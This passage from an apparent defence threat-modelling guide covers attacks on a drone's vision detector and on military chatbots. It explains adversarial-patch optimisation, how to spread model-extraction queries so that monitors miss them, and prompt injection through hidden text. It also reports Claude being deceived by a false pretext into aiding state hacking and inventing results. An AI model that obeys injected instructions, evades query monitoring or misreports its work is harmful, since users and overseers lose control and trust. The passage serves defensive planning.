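In RAND's definitions, the budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a rich criminal group could raise that much money. It could not buy the other things that define OC4, which include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

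The levels describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but reserve OC5 for very few targets. The threat model therefore depends on whether the drone's enemy would use one of its few OC5 operations on this detector. It almost certainly would not for a detector on a few dozen drones, but it might if the same model guided a whole country's air defences.

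RAND also describes the higher security levels more tentatively. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

To place attacks on this scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists, who helped to rate how feasible 38 methods of attack were at each level. In one example RAND published with the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. Both figures assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. They also allow for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, which includes some tolerance of being caught, so a planner who lowers the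 scores again because an attacker may fear being caught will underestimate the threat.

The ratings are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter most to a defence organisation. The experts agreed much less about these than about OC1 to OC3, and most of them thought that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. Several of the government specialists said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so public cases don't resolve the uncertainty. A few scattered figures show the scale of state activity. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a newspaper report that RAND cites, and a director of the FBI implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers.

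Leading AI companies appear to fall short of the security level needed against a state attacker. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (5 December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below SL3. That placement comes from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic also conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

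RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce within 6 to 12 months. SL3 is a modest goal, because these controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Armed forces have a direct interest in how well companies protect their model weights, since they rent those companies' models. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a chatbot that also runs on GenAI.mil, it could develop prompt injections on an exact copy and use them against the Pentagon's version only once they worked.

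The drone's detector fits RAND's scheme less well. RAND assumed that models are kept in a few data centres and take up terabytes, enough for a defender to notice someone copying them. A detector small enough for a drone's processor would fit on a memory card, and the army flies copies of it over enemy territory. RAND also left poisoning out of its list, since it was studying theft. A supplier at SL4 would be hard to steal from, but its level would be little evidence of whether someone had mislabelled its training frames.

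### What states have that others rarely do

In February 2026, Google's threat analysts reported four themes in attacks against defence suppliers (The Hacker News, 2026): attacks on organisations whose technology is used in the war in Ukraine, approaches to employees and abuse of the hiring process, break-ins through internet-facing equipment, and the risk from breaches at manufacturers. Google's *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* adds that drones are a particular focus and that China runs more campaigns against the sector than any other country. However, the number of campaigns is a poor measure of the danger, and Google can count only the campaigns it detects.

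**Recruited insiders.** Criminals bribe employees too, but a state can also offer an agent protection or a career, or threaten the agent's relatives at home. In one attempt well documented in the American courts, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation to obtain its designs for jet engine fan blades. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. States also place their own people. According to OODA Loop's summary of the Google report, North Korean groups have got inside defence firms, and Iranian operations have used fake recruitment portals to deliver malware. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. At the drone's supplier, the obvious recruit is someone who labels frames, because such workers are numerous and badly paid and their mistakes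 look innocent.

**Intercepted supplies.** A 2010 internal document of the US National Security Agency (NSA), published in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of routers and servers, installed surveillance implants and sent the packages on to the buyers. They needed the cooperation of others along the route, which a criminal group would struggle to arrange. An attacker could use the same technique to put altered processors into the drone.

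**Captured equipment.** In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact, and in 2014 it displayed what it called a working copy. Armies at war collect such wrecks all the time. Suppose that the imaginary army loses 20 drones a month behind enemy lines, and that the enemy has a 5% chance of extracting the parameters from each. The chance that it succeeds at least once in a month is then

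1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The attempts are not fully independent, since a technician who defeats the protection once can probably do it again, and a method that fails on the first drone may fail on all 20. Still, an army that loses drones at this rate should not plan on its parameters staying secret for a year.

A state can legally compel companies to help it. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. American law can also compel communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. RAND warns that an organisation will find it significantly harder to protect its model weights in a country whose own intelligence services use state power this way. For the drone, the planner should list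 every country with legal authority over the supplier, its cloud provider and its chip maker.

**Unknown software flaws.** A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet discovered, so no update protects against it. Stuxnet used four. Criminals can buy zero-days, but a state can keep a stock of them. RAND points out that such a stock makes the usual cost estimates misleading. If a flaw costs $500,000 to find, a criminal may need to recover that sum from one victim, while an intelligence service that already has the flaw pays little extra to use it on a small drone company.

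A state attacker can keep access to a network for years before using it, which a company that needs revenue every quarter could not do. American agencies disclosed in February 2024 that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, Luke McNamara, a threat analyst at Google, describes a similar pattern at defence suppliers, where intruders both steal research and prepare access.

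### Why skill no longer points to a state

Planners used to treat technical skill as a sign of a state attacker, because few others could assemble enough experts, but a lack of skill never ruled a state out. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how TA419, a group Proofpoint considers aligned with China, targeted American experts on AI policy in July 2026. The group posed as the former White House science official Lynne Parker and as a well-known economist. Its first emails invited the experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report, and contained no links.

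People who replied received a link to a fake file-sharing page. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them, so the attackers could take over the logged-in session. The fake login window came from a free open-source tool, and a competent individual could have run the technical side on an OC2 budget.

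The main sign of a state attacker was the choice of victims. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story, reports that the July campaign targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on matters such as export controls and AI regulation. A criminal would find little to sell in their mailboxes. Proofpoint also based its attribution on the group's malware and servers, and on earlier targets that included defence contractors. In February the group had impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an analyst, with a subject line about the military's use of the company's Claude models. One of the July targets, Alex Engler, became suspicious and checked with colleagues, which defeated the attack without any software.

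AI now also makes an attacker's skill weaker evidence of state backing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it named GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group told Anthropic's model Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm, and used it to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in at four to six decisions per campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented results, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic published no technical indicators that outsiders could use to test its account.

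The UK's AI Security Institute has measured the same ability under controlled conditions. It built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps in sequence. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders watching it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small and poorly guarded organisations, and the drone's supplier may well be one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers are moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale.

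If software did 85% of the keyboard work in an OC4 operation, a criminal group of 15 could match the keyboard part of a 100-person state operation. The saving across the whole operation would be smaller, because Anthropic's percentage doesn't cover work such as recruiting an agent or intercepting a parcel.

Invented numbers show what happens to the inference. Suppose that one in five intrusions at defence suppliers is the work of a state, that 90% of state intrusions look highly skilled, and that 5% of the others do. A skilled intrusion then comes from a state with probability

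0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

If AI raises the share of non-state intrusions that are skilled from 5% to 45%, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.33 that the attacker is a state. The investigator has seen the same intrusion, but the conclusion has changed from probably a state to probably not. A threat model that uses skill to separate states from criminals needs to replace it with things AI does not supply, such as a placed employee, a diverted shipment, or years of access that nobody used to make money.

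### What official frameworks ask of defence bodies

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. Planners use it as a checklist of techniques and as a shared vocabulary for reports. The latest NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. Both are voluntary. The taxonomy covers the aim, access and knowledge entries of the drone's threat model well, but planners need other sources for the attacker's patience and tolerance of being caught.

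American defence rules are binding. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, requires testing to show that such weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must describe the adversary before they can run such a test. The directive covers weapons but not surveillance, so it would apply to a strike drone with the same detector but not to the imaginary surveillance drone.

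Suppliers who handle sensitive defence information follow separate rules, set in their contracts, which require them to report a cyber incident within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. These images can later support operator attribution, but they may no longer exist if an engineer finds the backdoor a year after the supplier reports the break-in. The third and highest level of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, is specifically for protection against advanced attackers such as states, but its controls protect information on networks and do not test whether a model behaves correctly.

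Congress has begun to fill that gap through the yearly defence authorisation acts. Section 1512 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that provide AI to the Pentagon, and the framework must address insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. The act for fiscal year 2025 directed the NSA's AI Security Center to prepare guidance against attacks on AI systems.

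Britain's government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers and operators should carry out threat modelling that covers attacks such as poisoning, and repeat it when they change the system. The defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, is binding on its staff and treats security as part of showing that a system is fit for use. NATO's principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, commit them to testing the security and robustness of AI applications throughout the applications' life. None of these documents describes the army's enemy, so the army has to do that itself.

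### A threat model for the drone

The drone has at least two state attackers, and they differ too much to share one description. The brigade on the other side of the front has little time and does not mind being detected, while the enemy's intelligence service can spend years on an attack and very much wants to stay hidden.

| Entry | Enemy brigade at the front | Enemy intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
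| What the army protects | Correct detections during a mission | Parameters, labelled frames and the supplier's training process |
| Aim | Move lorries past the drone; draw fire onto decoys | Learn how the detector fails; keep a hidden fault ready for an offensive |
| Access | Everything in the camera's view; drones that come down | Supplier's staff and network; shipments; wrecks that the brigade sends back |
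| Knowledge | Guesswork at first; black-box once it has a working drone | White-box if a theft or an extraction succeeds |
| Resources | A few technicians, a printer and public software, about OC2 | OC4 as a matter of routine; OC5 only if the detector could decide a campaign |
| Patience | Days or weeks | Years |
| Tolerance of being caught | High | Low in peacetime; in war, limited by fear of losing its agent |
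| Attacks to withstand | New paint, decoys, printed panels, transfer attacks | Phishing, bribed staff, poisoned frames, altered parameters, readout of captured processors |
| Evidence to keep | Raw footage, recovered panels, time and place | Access logs, a sealed copy of each delivered version, records of who labelled which frame |
| Risks the army accepts | A single lorry slipping through | An OC5 operation against the supplier |

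The most dangerous attack combines capabilities from both columns. The service steals the parameters, computes a pattern that defeats this detector and gives the brigade a file to print. The brigade still looks like an OC2 attacker with a printer, but its panels were designed with white-box knowledge. An army that modelled only the brigade would attribute a very effective panel to luck and retrain the detector. In the calculation about leaks, the loss from this mistake was 41.

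The planner should update the table as the war changes. If the army loses a drone intact for the first time, the planner should change the brigade's knowledge from guesswork to black-box that day and raise the probability of a leak. A commander should sign the row on accepted risks, because a planner who leaves it blank still accepts those risks without telling anyone.

### Two common errors

Some planners enter the maximum in every row because they assume a state can do anything. The resulting threat model cannot rank defences, because such an attacker gets past all of them. It can also lead an army to choose protection that harms the mission. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what an SL5 site for running models would involve, including one-way data links, limited connectivity and fixed software. A detector needs new training whenever the enemy repaints its lorries,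 so fixed software would help the brigade more than the service. The assumption also undermines investigations, because every lorry the detector misses in fog becomes a suspected attack if the enemy could always have caused the miss.

Engineers usually test a model against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, because a defence should not depend on secrecy. This is clearly right for the detector, since 20 drones are lost each month and the enemy could recover the model from one of them. But assuming that the enemy knows the parameters does not require assuming that it can also alter the training frames, bribe the commander and wait ten years.

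The opposite error is to copy the threat model of a commercial firm. A firm typically worries about thieves who want money or a copy of its model, fear the police and must work through its network. The brigade does not want to own the detector, is beyond the reach of the police, and physically holds some of the firm's hardware. A commercial threat model also tends to stop at about OC3, the level that RAND's 262 controls address. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that this is too low even for the leading AI companies. He thinks they should be treated as strategic national assets, and notes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months. His claim that Chinese services are "very likely" targeting the companies is a judgement, but a reasonable one given their record at other technology firms.

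The commercial model is still a good place to start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several routes feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A state will also use those routes if they are open, because they take little effort and reveal nothing about who is using them. The drone's supplier should close them before it buys anything designed to stop an OC4 attacker. Closing them also helps with attribution, because an intruder who still gets in must have used a rarer method.

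## Deceiving a deployed model through its inputs

The enemy brigade in the drone's threat model has a few technicians, a printer and public software. To get a supply column past the detector, they must learn something about the detector, design a pattern using a surrogate model, put the pattern on real lorries and find out whether it worked. Researchers have published a great deal about designing patterns and much less about using them outdoors, where the patterns have worked less well.

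### Learning about the detector

The technicians learn most from a captured drone. They can either extract the detector's parameters or run it on thousands of pictures and record its outputs. The army doesn't notice because none of this crosses its network. Once the army retrains the detector, the technicians' version is still a good surrogate but no longer an exact copy.

Without a wreck, they can start from a public model, as the supplier probably did. Companies often take a model that already recognises everyday objects and continue training it on their own pictures, which engineers call fine-tuning. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, made a car detector this way from YOLOv3, a free model, and about 20,000 public overhead images. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch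 Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, needed only one to eight hours on a graphics processor for each of their models. The enemy can't download the supplier's own labelled frames from the war, so its surrogate will share the base model's weaknesses but lack some of what the detector learned from those frames.

The technicians could also build their surrogate by model extraction, which suits models that answer queries over a network. The drone's detector runs on board and does not answer such queries, but a command post may well use an image recognition or threat detection service that many units share.

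### Copying a model that many clients use

Defenders usually look for model copying by monitoring each client separately. A method called PRADA measures the distances between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm if they do not follow the bell curve typical of ordinary use. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, argue that this assumes a lone attacker, whereas a state can spread its queries over many identities. The team, from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presented the work at a military communications conference in May 2026.

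The simulated attacker could use up to 2,500 queries to try to copy a model. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of attack queries that the defence caught.

| Attack | What the defence watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | Each client separately | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients | Each client separately | – | 0% |
| 400 clients | All queries together | 100% | 83.1% |
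| 400 clients, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | All queries together | 1.0% | 99.3% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, too few for the statistical test to run. Pooling the queries made the attack detectable again until the attacker hid it in harmless traffic. In the last row, only 1% of the traffic was hostile, so flagging every query would also have given a precision of 1%. The alarms therefore gave the operators almost no information.

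To stay hidden, the attacker needed about 250,000 queries instead of 2,500. On a military network, the attacker would also need 400 accounts, each normally belonging to an identified person, and stealing that many is a separate operation that can fail. The target in the simulation was a small network that reads handwritten digits, and Schwarzer and colleagues report how well the attack stayed hidden but not how good the copy was. Their results are good evidence against relying on client-by-client monitoring, but weak evidence that anyone could copy a military model this way. The team recommends that defenders track what all the queries together reveal about the model, which requires the service to keep a common log.

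### Designing the pattern

Once the technicians have a surrogate, they design a patch, a printed pattern that covers part of the scene. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for overhead car detection, notes that a patch on a car roof is a weaker attack than the usual white-box one, because the attacker controls only a small part of the image. But the patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous to a camera, so its colours can differ from the roof's as much as the printer allows.

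Du and colleagues searched for the pattern P that minimises

L(P) = max S(P) + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P)

S(P) is the set of objectness scores that the surrogate gives in a picture containing the patch. Objectness is the model's confidence that a box contains any object. The attacker has to reduce the highest score, since one remaining box is enough to reveal the car. NPS, the non-printability score, grows as the colours get further from those a printer can produce. TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle. The optimiser repeats the calculation over hundreds of pictures of the site, randomly changing the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast each time, so that the pattern is more likely to work during a real flight.

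The weight given to the smoothness term strongly affects how well a patch works. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied this weight for a pattern laid around a car. With no smoothing, the pattern reduced the detector's scores by 33% on average. A weight of 1.0 increased the reduction to 81%, but at 40 the pattern was almost a uniform colour and the reduction fell to 47%. Training with simulated rain, snow and fog generally made the patches less effective at lowering scores.

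The technicians also need one pattern that works on every lorry, which makes the attack much less effective. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss in simulation on a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background. Attacks succeeded in all 24 test pictures when each had its own printable pattern, but in only 10 of them when a single printable pattern was used for all vehicles. The brigade cannot change its panels for every video frame, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Striking pictures in which a patch hides a vehicle from a model often use a pattern fitted to that one picture.

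Even this figure overstates the danger to the drone, because the drone's model draws boxes. Shrestha and colleagues also attacked four box-drawing detectors in simulation, including one whose parameters they had used to design the pattern. The optimised pattern raised the rate of missed vehicles by at most 2.6 percentage points more than an ordinary decal of the same size did. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof.

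Woo and Lee found a much larger effect when they pasted patches digitally into pictures of one street. An optimised roof patch lowered their detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern lowered it to 20%, so most of the drop here too came from covering the roof. The results of the two studies probably differ because Shrestha and colleagues made the attacker's task more realistic. They simulated the printing and the camera and tested the pattern on vehicles that had not been used to design it, while Woo and Lee attacked a known detector at a known site.

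### From the screen to a lorry's roof

Distance removes detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed a square decal 2 metres wide, made up of 256 by 256 coloured dots, for a camera in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The number of dots across one pixel is

256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

The camera thus averages about 50 dots into a single colour, and any finer pattern of light and dark turns grey. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in the picture. If the drone flies twice as high with the same lens, the decal shrinks to 18 pixels wide and the attacker has a quarter as many pixels to work with.

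In their simulation, the decal's success rate fell sharply with height. Against the segmentation model it was designed for, and viewed from nearly overhead, the decal worked 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it pointed more than 60 degrees from vertical. Light mattered less, with success between 11% and 17% from morning to evening.

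Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the optimiser to the colours their printer had produced. This made the patch attack stronger on three of six conventional segmentation models and weaker on some others, although most researchers had assumed that the restriction would weaken a patch. The team tested two explanations, that printable colours are duller and that there are fewer of them, but the results supported neither.

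If a drone has several sensors, an attacker has to disguise a lorry consistently across all of them. A printed panel changes how the lorry looks to an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera can still pick up its warm engine, and radar can still pick up its metal. A lorry that is missing from the video but present in the thermal image looks suspicious.

### Tests with printed patches

| Test | Target and height | Result |
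|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three real cars, from 40 m and 60 m | Average scores fell by 25 to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | A Jeep in the desert, mostly from about 120 m | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model cars, at the equivalent of 21 to 49 m | 0 successes in 21 attempts |

Du and colleagues filmed cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone, with patterned panels of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs. Their percentages measure how far the detector's confidence fell, not how many cars it missed. If a car scored 0.9 without a panel, the largest reduction would bring it to about 0.18, below the detection threshold of 0.5, and the detector would miss it. The smallest would leave it at about 0.67, and the detector would still find it. Conditions were unusually favourable to the attackers, who knew the detector's parameters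 and had designed the patterns on pictures of the same two sites. The team did not film cars carrying a random pattern, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from covering the roof.

Strips laid on the ground around a car worked best in computer tests, but in the field they worked less well than roof panels. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which shifts with the viewpoint, whereas a roof panel moves with the vehicle. Their paper reprints the physical measurements of Du and colleagues, so it is not a second field test.

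Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep in California and tested patches against four versions of a detector. In digital tests, the larger patch had reduced one version's mean average precision from 45% to zero. None of the patches worked when printed. To check for a mistake, the team photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the patches affected the detector as intended. They suspected a problem of scale, and their figures support this. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite pictures with 30 centimetres to the pixel, equivalent to 48 metres on the ground, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide. They had randomly varied the size of only one patch during its design.

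The conclusion that the real threat may be overstated is therefore based partly on a poorly prepared attack. The patches were also meant to produce false detections and make the model miss nearby objects, which is a different task from hiding the vehicle underneath.

The 2026 test with model cars was more careful about scale and still found nothing. Zero successes in 21 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero. Shrestha and colleagues calculated the highest rate p that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

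(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.13

This does not exclude the 12% their simulation predicted. The photographs also came from only seven separate poses. If each pose counts as one independent attempt, the same formula gives an upper limit of 35%. In the session's one success, the camera was closer than the range under test.

A brigade that prints a small panel with a pattern computed from a public model should not expect it to hide a lorry from a drone at 100 metres. The planner should worry more about an attacker whose intelligence service might supply the detector's parameters and footage from the right altitude, because Du and colleagues had comparable advantages when they reduced a detector's scores. Hartnett and colleagues point out that simple methods of camouflage and decoy already exist. Either attacker could use these, so a computed pattern is interesting only if it works better.

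### Finding out whether it worked

The enemy cannot see the drone's boxes, so its technicians have to judge the panels from what the army does next. Suppose the army normally shells 40% of the columns that pass under its drones, and five columns with panels get through untouched. The probability of this happening by luck alone is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

Five journeys without shelling are encouraging but not conclusive. Ten would be much stronger evidence, with a 0.6% probability of occurring by chance, but during that time the weather may change, the battery may run short of shells, or an analyst may spot the lorries and lose them again. An army that discovers the panels can also hold its fire for a few days so that the enemy relies on them to protect something more valuable.

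The brigade could first test the panels on a captured drone, or fly its own drone over them with the surrogate on board. The second test would show whether the pattern still fools the surrogate at a distance and in sunlight, but not whether it would fool the real detector.

### Chinese doctrine on "counter-AI warfare"

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a target in its own right. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, 2025) describes a concept that PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, set out in May 2025. The concept divides the target into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once.

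Attacks on data range from feeding in junk or corrupted examples to changing how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Coatings and emitters can imitate another vehicle, including the vibration of its engine. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points, and adversarial patches would belong in this category. Attacks on computing power include missiles and cyberattacks against data centres and their links, as well as electromagnetic noise that ties up scarce processors. The drone in the example runs its detector on board, so it does not depend on a data centre. But the commercial system it resembles follows at most 16 targets at a time, so a large number of decoys could in principle use up its capacity.

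Chinese troops practise parts of this. In one exercise at the Zhurihe training ground, the Red side set out dummy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took them for artillery, and Blue gave away its positions by firing on them. The exercise controllers announced that Blue had lost more than half its fire units. A drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in 2023. Chinese writers also worry about their own side, and PLA Daily has called for training commanders to know when to overrule a model.

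None of this establishes that China can defeat a foreign military model. The account of the Zhurihe exercise comes from the winning commander and does not separate the software's mistakes from those of Blue's officers. Dummy guns have long fooled people without any software involved. Chinese companies sell camouflage that they say hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, but the evidence for this is a sales catalogue rather than a test.

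Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products that China's army issued in 2023 and 2024. Some sought a library of algorithms for jamming communications and AI tools that interfere with satellite signals, and both fit the idea of attacking an enemy's links. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues caution that the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system. In a threat model, a planner can reasonably have high confidence in China's intent but much less in its ability.

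### Russian, Ukrainian and American practice

In 2023, satellite pictures showed that Russian crews had covered the wings of some bombers with car tyres. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as a simple change that makes an aircraft hard for image-recognition models to identify. Her remark does not establish why the crews used them. Ukraine has used wooden copies of American rocket launchers as decoys, which reportedly fooled Russian drone operators. There is no public evidence that the tyres or the decoys caused a deployed model to fail in combat.

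The United States has funded systematic testing through DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began around 2020 and developed defences and ways to compare them. Its teams released a test platform called Armory and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Developers can use such tools to find out which of two defences copes better with a known attack, but the tools cannot show how a complete drone behaves over a front line.

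DARPA started another programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to answer that question. In its briefing for prospective participants, DARPA (2025) called the operational security risks of battlefield AI "unknown". On the programme's page, it adds that the attacks in the research literature "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", because researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. This admission is notable because DARPA has funded such research for years, and it fits the results with printed patches.

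SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems as an enemy would. Bastian, who manages SABER and wrote the 2022 briefing on resilience, says in an interview on DARPA's site that people know various ways to attack these systems but have not fully explored how an enemy might combine them. Against the drone, for example, the enemy might jam the radio link so that no analyst sees the video, and also use a panel to lower the detector's scores. Neither measure would be enough alone if the crew could still see the lorries.

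According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme begins with four months of planning, then teams spend nine months running four exercises and repeatedly testing unmanned ground vehicles. The work is still under way. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop protection against adversarial attacks and tools for evaluating ground and air systems, and to take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any test results, so the gap in the evidence that SABER confirmed remains.

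### Prompt injection against military chatbots

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in those documents, sometimes in white text on a white background or in type too small for a person to notice. Air Force Times describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid commands in a document about horses. When a user asked OpenAI's browser to analyse the document, it responded "Trust No AI".

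The attacker does not need a surrogate model, a printer or knowledge of the model's parameters, although a copy of the model would help them choose the wording. The damage depends on what the chatbot can do. A chatbot that only writes summaries can mislead an officer, while one that can open files and send messages can also leak the files.

Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyber unit, told the newspaper that a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". He does not think anyone can prevent it completely and recommends restricting which data the assistant can reach, so that an injected model is like an insider who cannot leave one room. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has also called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users limit the data commercial models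 may read. Andre Slonopas, a National Guard member who uses the tool, is confident in the Army's defences. Ask Sage's founder says that his company has stopped every attack on it, but outsiders cannot check this. Caspi also has a commercial interest, since he runs a security company, but his advice to limit access is sensible regardless.

Measured success rates depend heavily on the model, its permissions and the number of attempts. In a large public competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions into 22 AI agents from leading developers, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. If each document that the enemy plants had a 3% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 would work is

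1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The competitors could see the model's replies and improve their wording, which an enemy outside the command post usually cannot do. But the enemy needs only one success and can leave documents in every building it abandons. The competition's models are now more than a year old and none was a military system, so the 3% illustrates how attempts add up but should not serve as an estimate for GenAI.mil.

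### What each attack leaves behind

An attacker who queries a captured drone leaves its owner no evidence except the record that the drone was lost. Queries to a shared service leave logs, but the work of Schwarzer and colleagues implies that investigators must compare all clients over a long period. The accounts used to send the queries may be more informative than the queries themselves, and they are evidence for operator attribution because somebody had to register, steal or pay for them.

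A fooled detector produces no error message. The drone reports fewer vehicles, so investigators may not know which part of its recorded footage to examine. In the successful simulated attacks that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate for one detector, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the threshold. The drone should therefore store weak detections as well as confident ones. A series of detections that score 0.45 and move along a road at the speed of a lorry is a good reason to look at the footage. Woo and Lee similarly recommend checking whether a detection flickers or vanishes from one frame to the next, though dust and trees can also cause this.

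A recovered panel gives investigators more evidence. They can examine its ink, paper and glue as in any forensic case, and look for signs of the source model in the pattern. If the pattern has no detail finer than about 6 centimetres, its makers may have designed it for a camera with pixels of that size on the ground, and hence for a certain height. If it uses an odd but limited set of colours, they may have measured which colours a particular printer could produce. These inferences are plausible given how such patterns are made, but the experiments described here did not test them. Ordinary paint and dummy guns also leave physical evidence, but making them involves no computation that investigators could reconstruct.

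Receivers can record a jamming signal and sometimes trace it to a transmitter. Prompt injection leaves the most readable trace, because the planted document contains the attacker's exact instruction, if the command post keeps the original file and the chatbot's log. How the document arrived can point to a person. The language of the instruction is poor evidence of who wrote it, since anyone can use translation software. A military official told Air Force Times that he can now program in Chinese with ChatGPT's help, although he does not speak the language.

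## Corrupting training data, suppliers and hardware

The enemy brigade at the front can only alter what the drone's camera sees, but the enemy's intelligence service can also tamper with the detector itself. People collect and label frames, the supplier builds on a free public model, and the army later installs updates on a processor from another company. A change at any of these points can stay in the detector on every flight, whatever the height or the weather.

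### Where an attacker can get in

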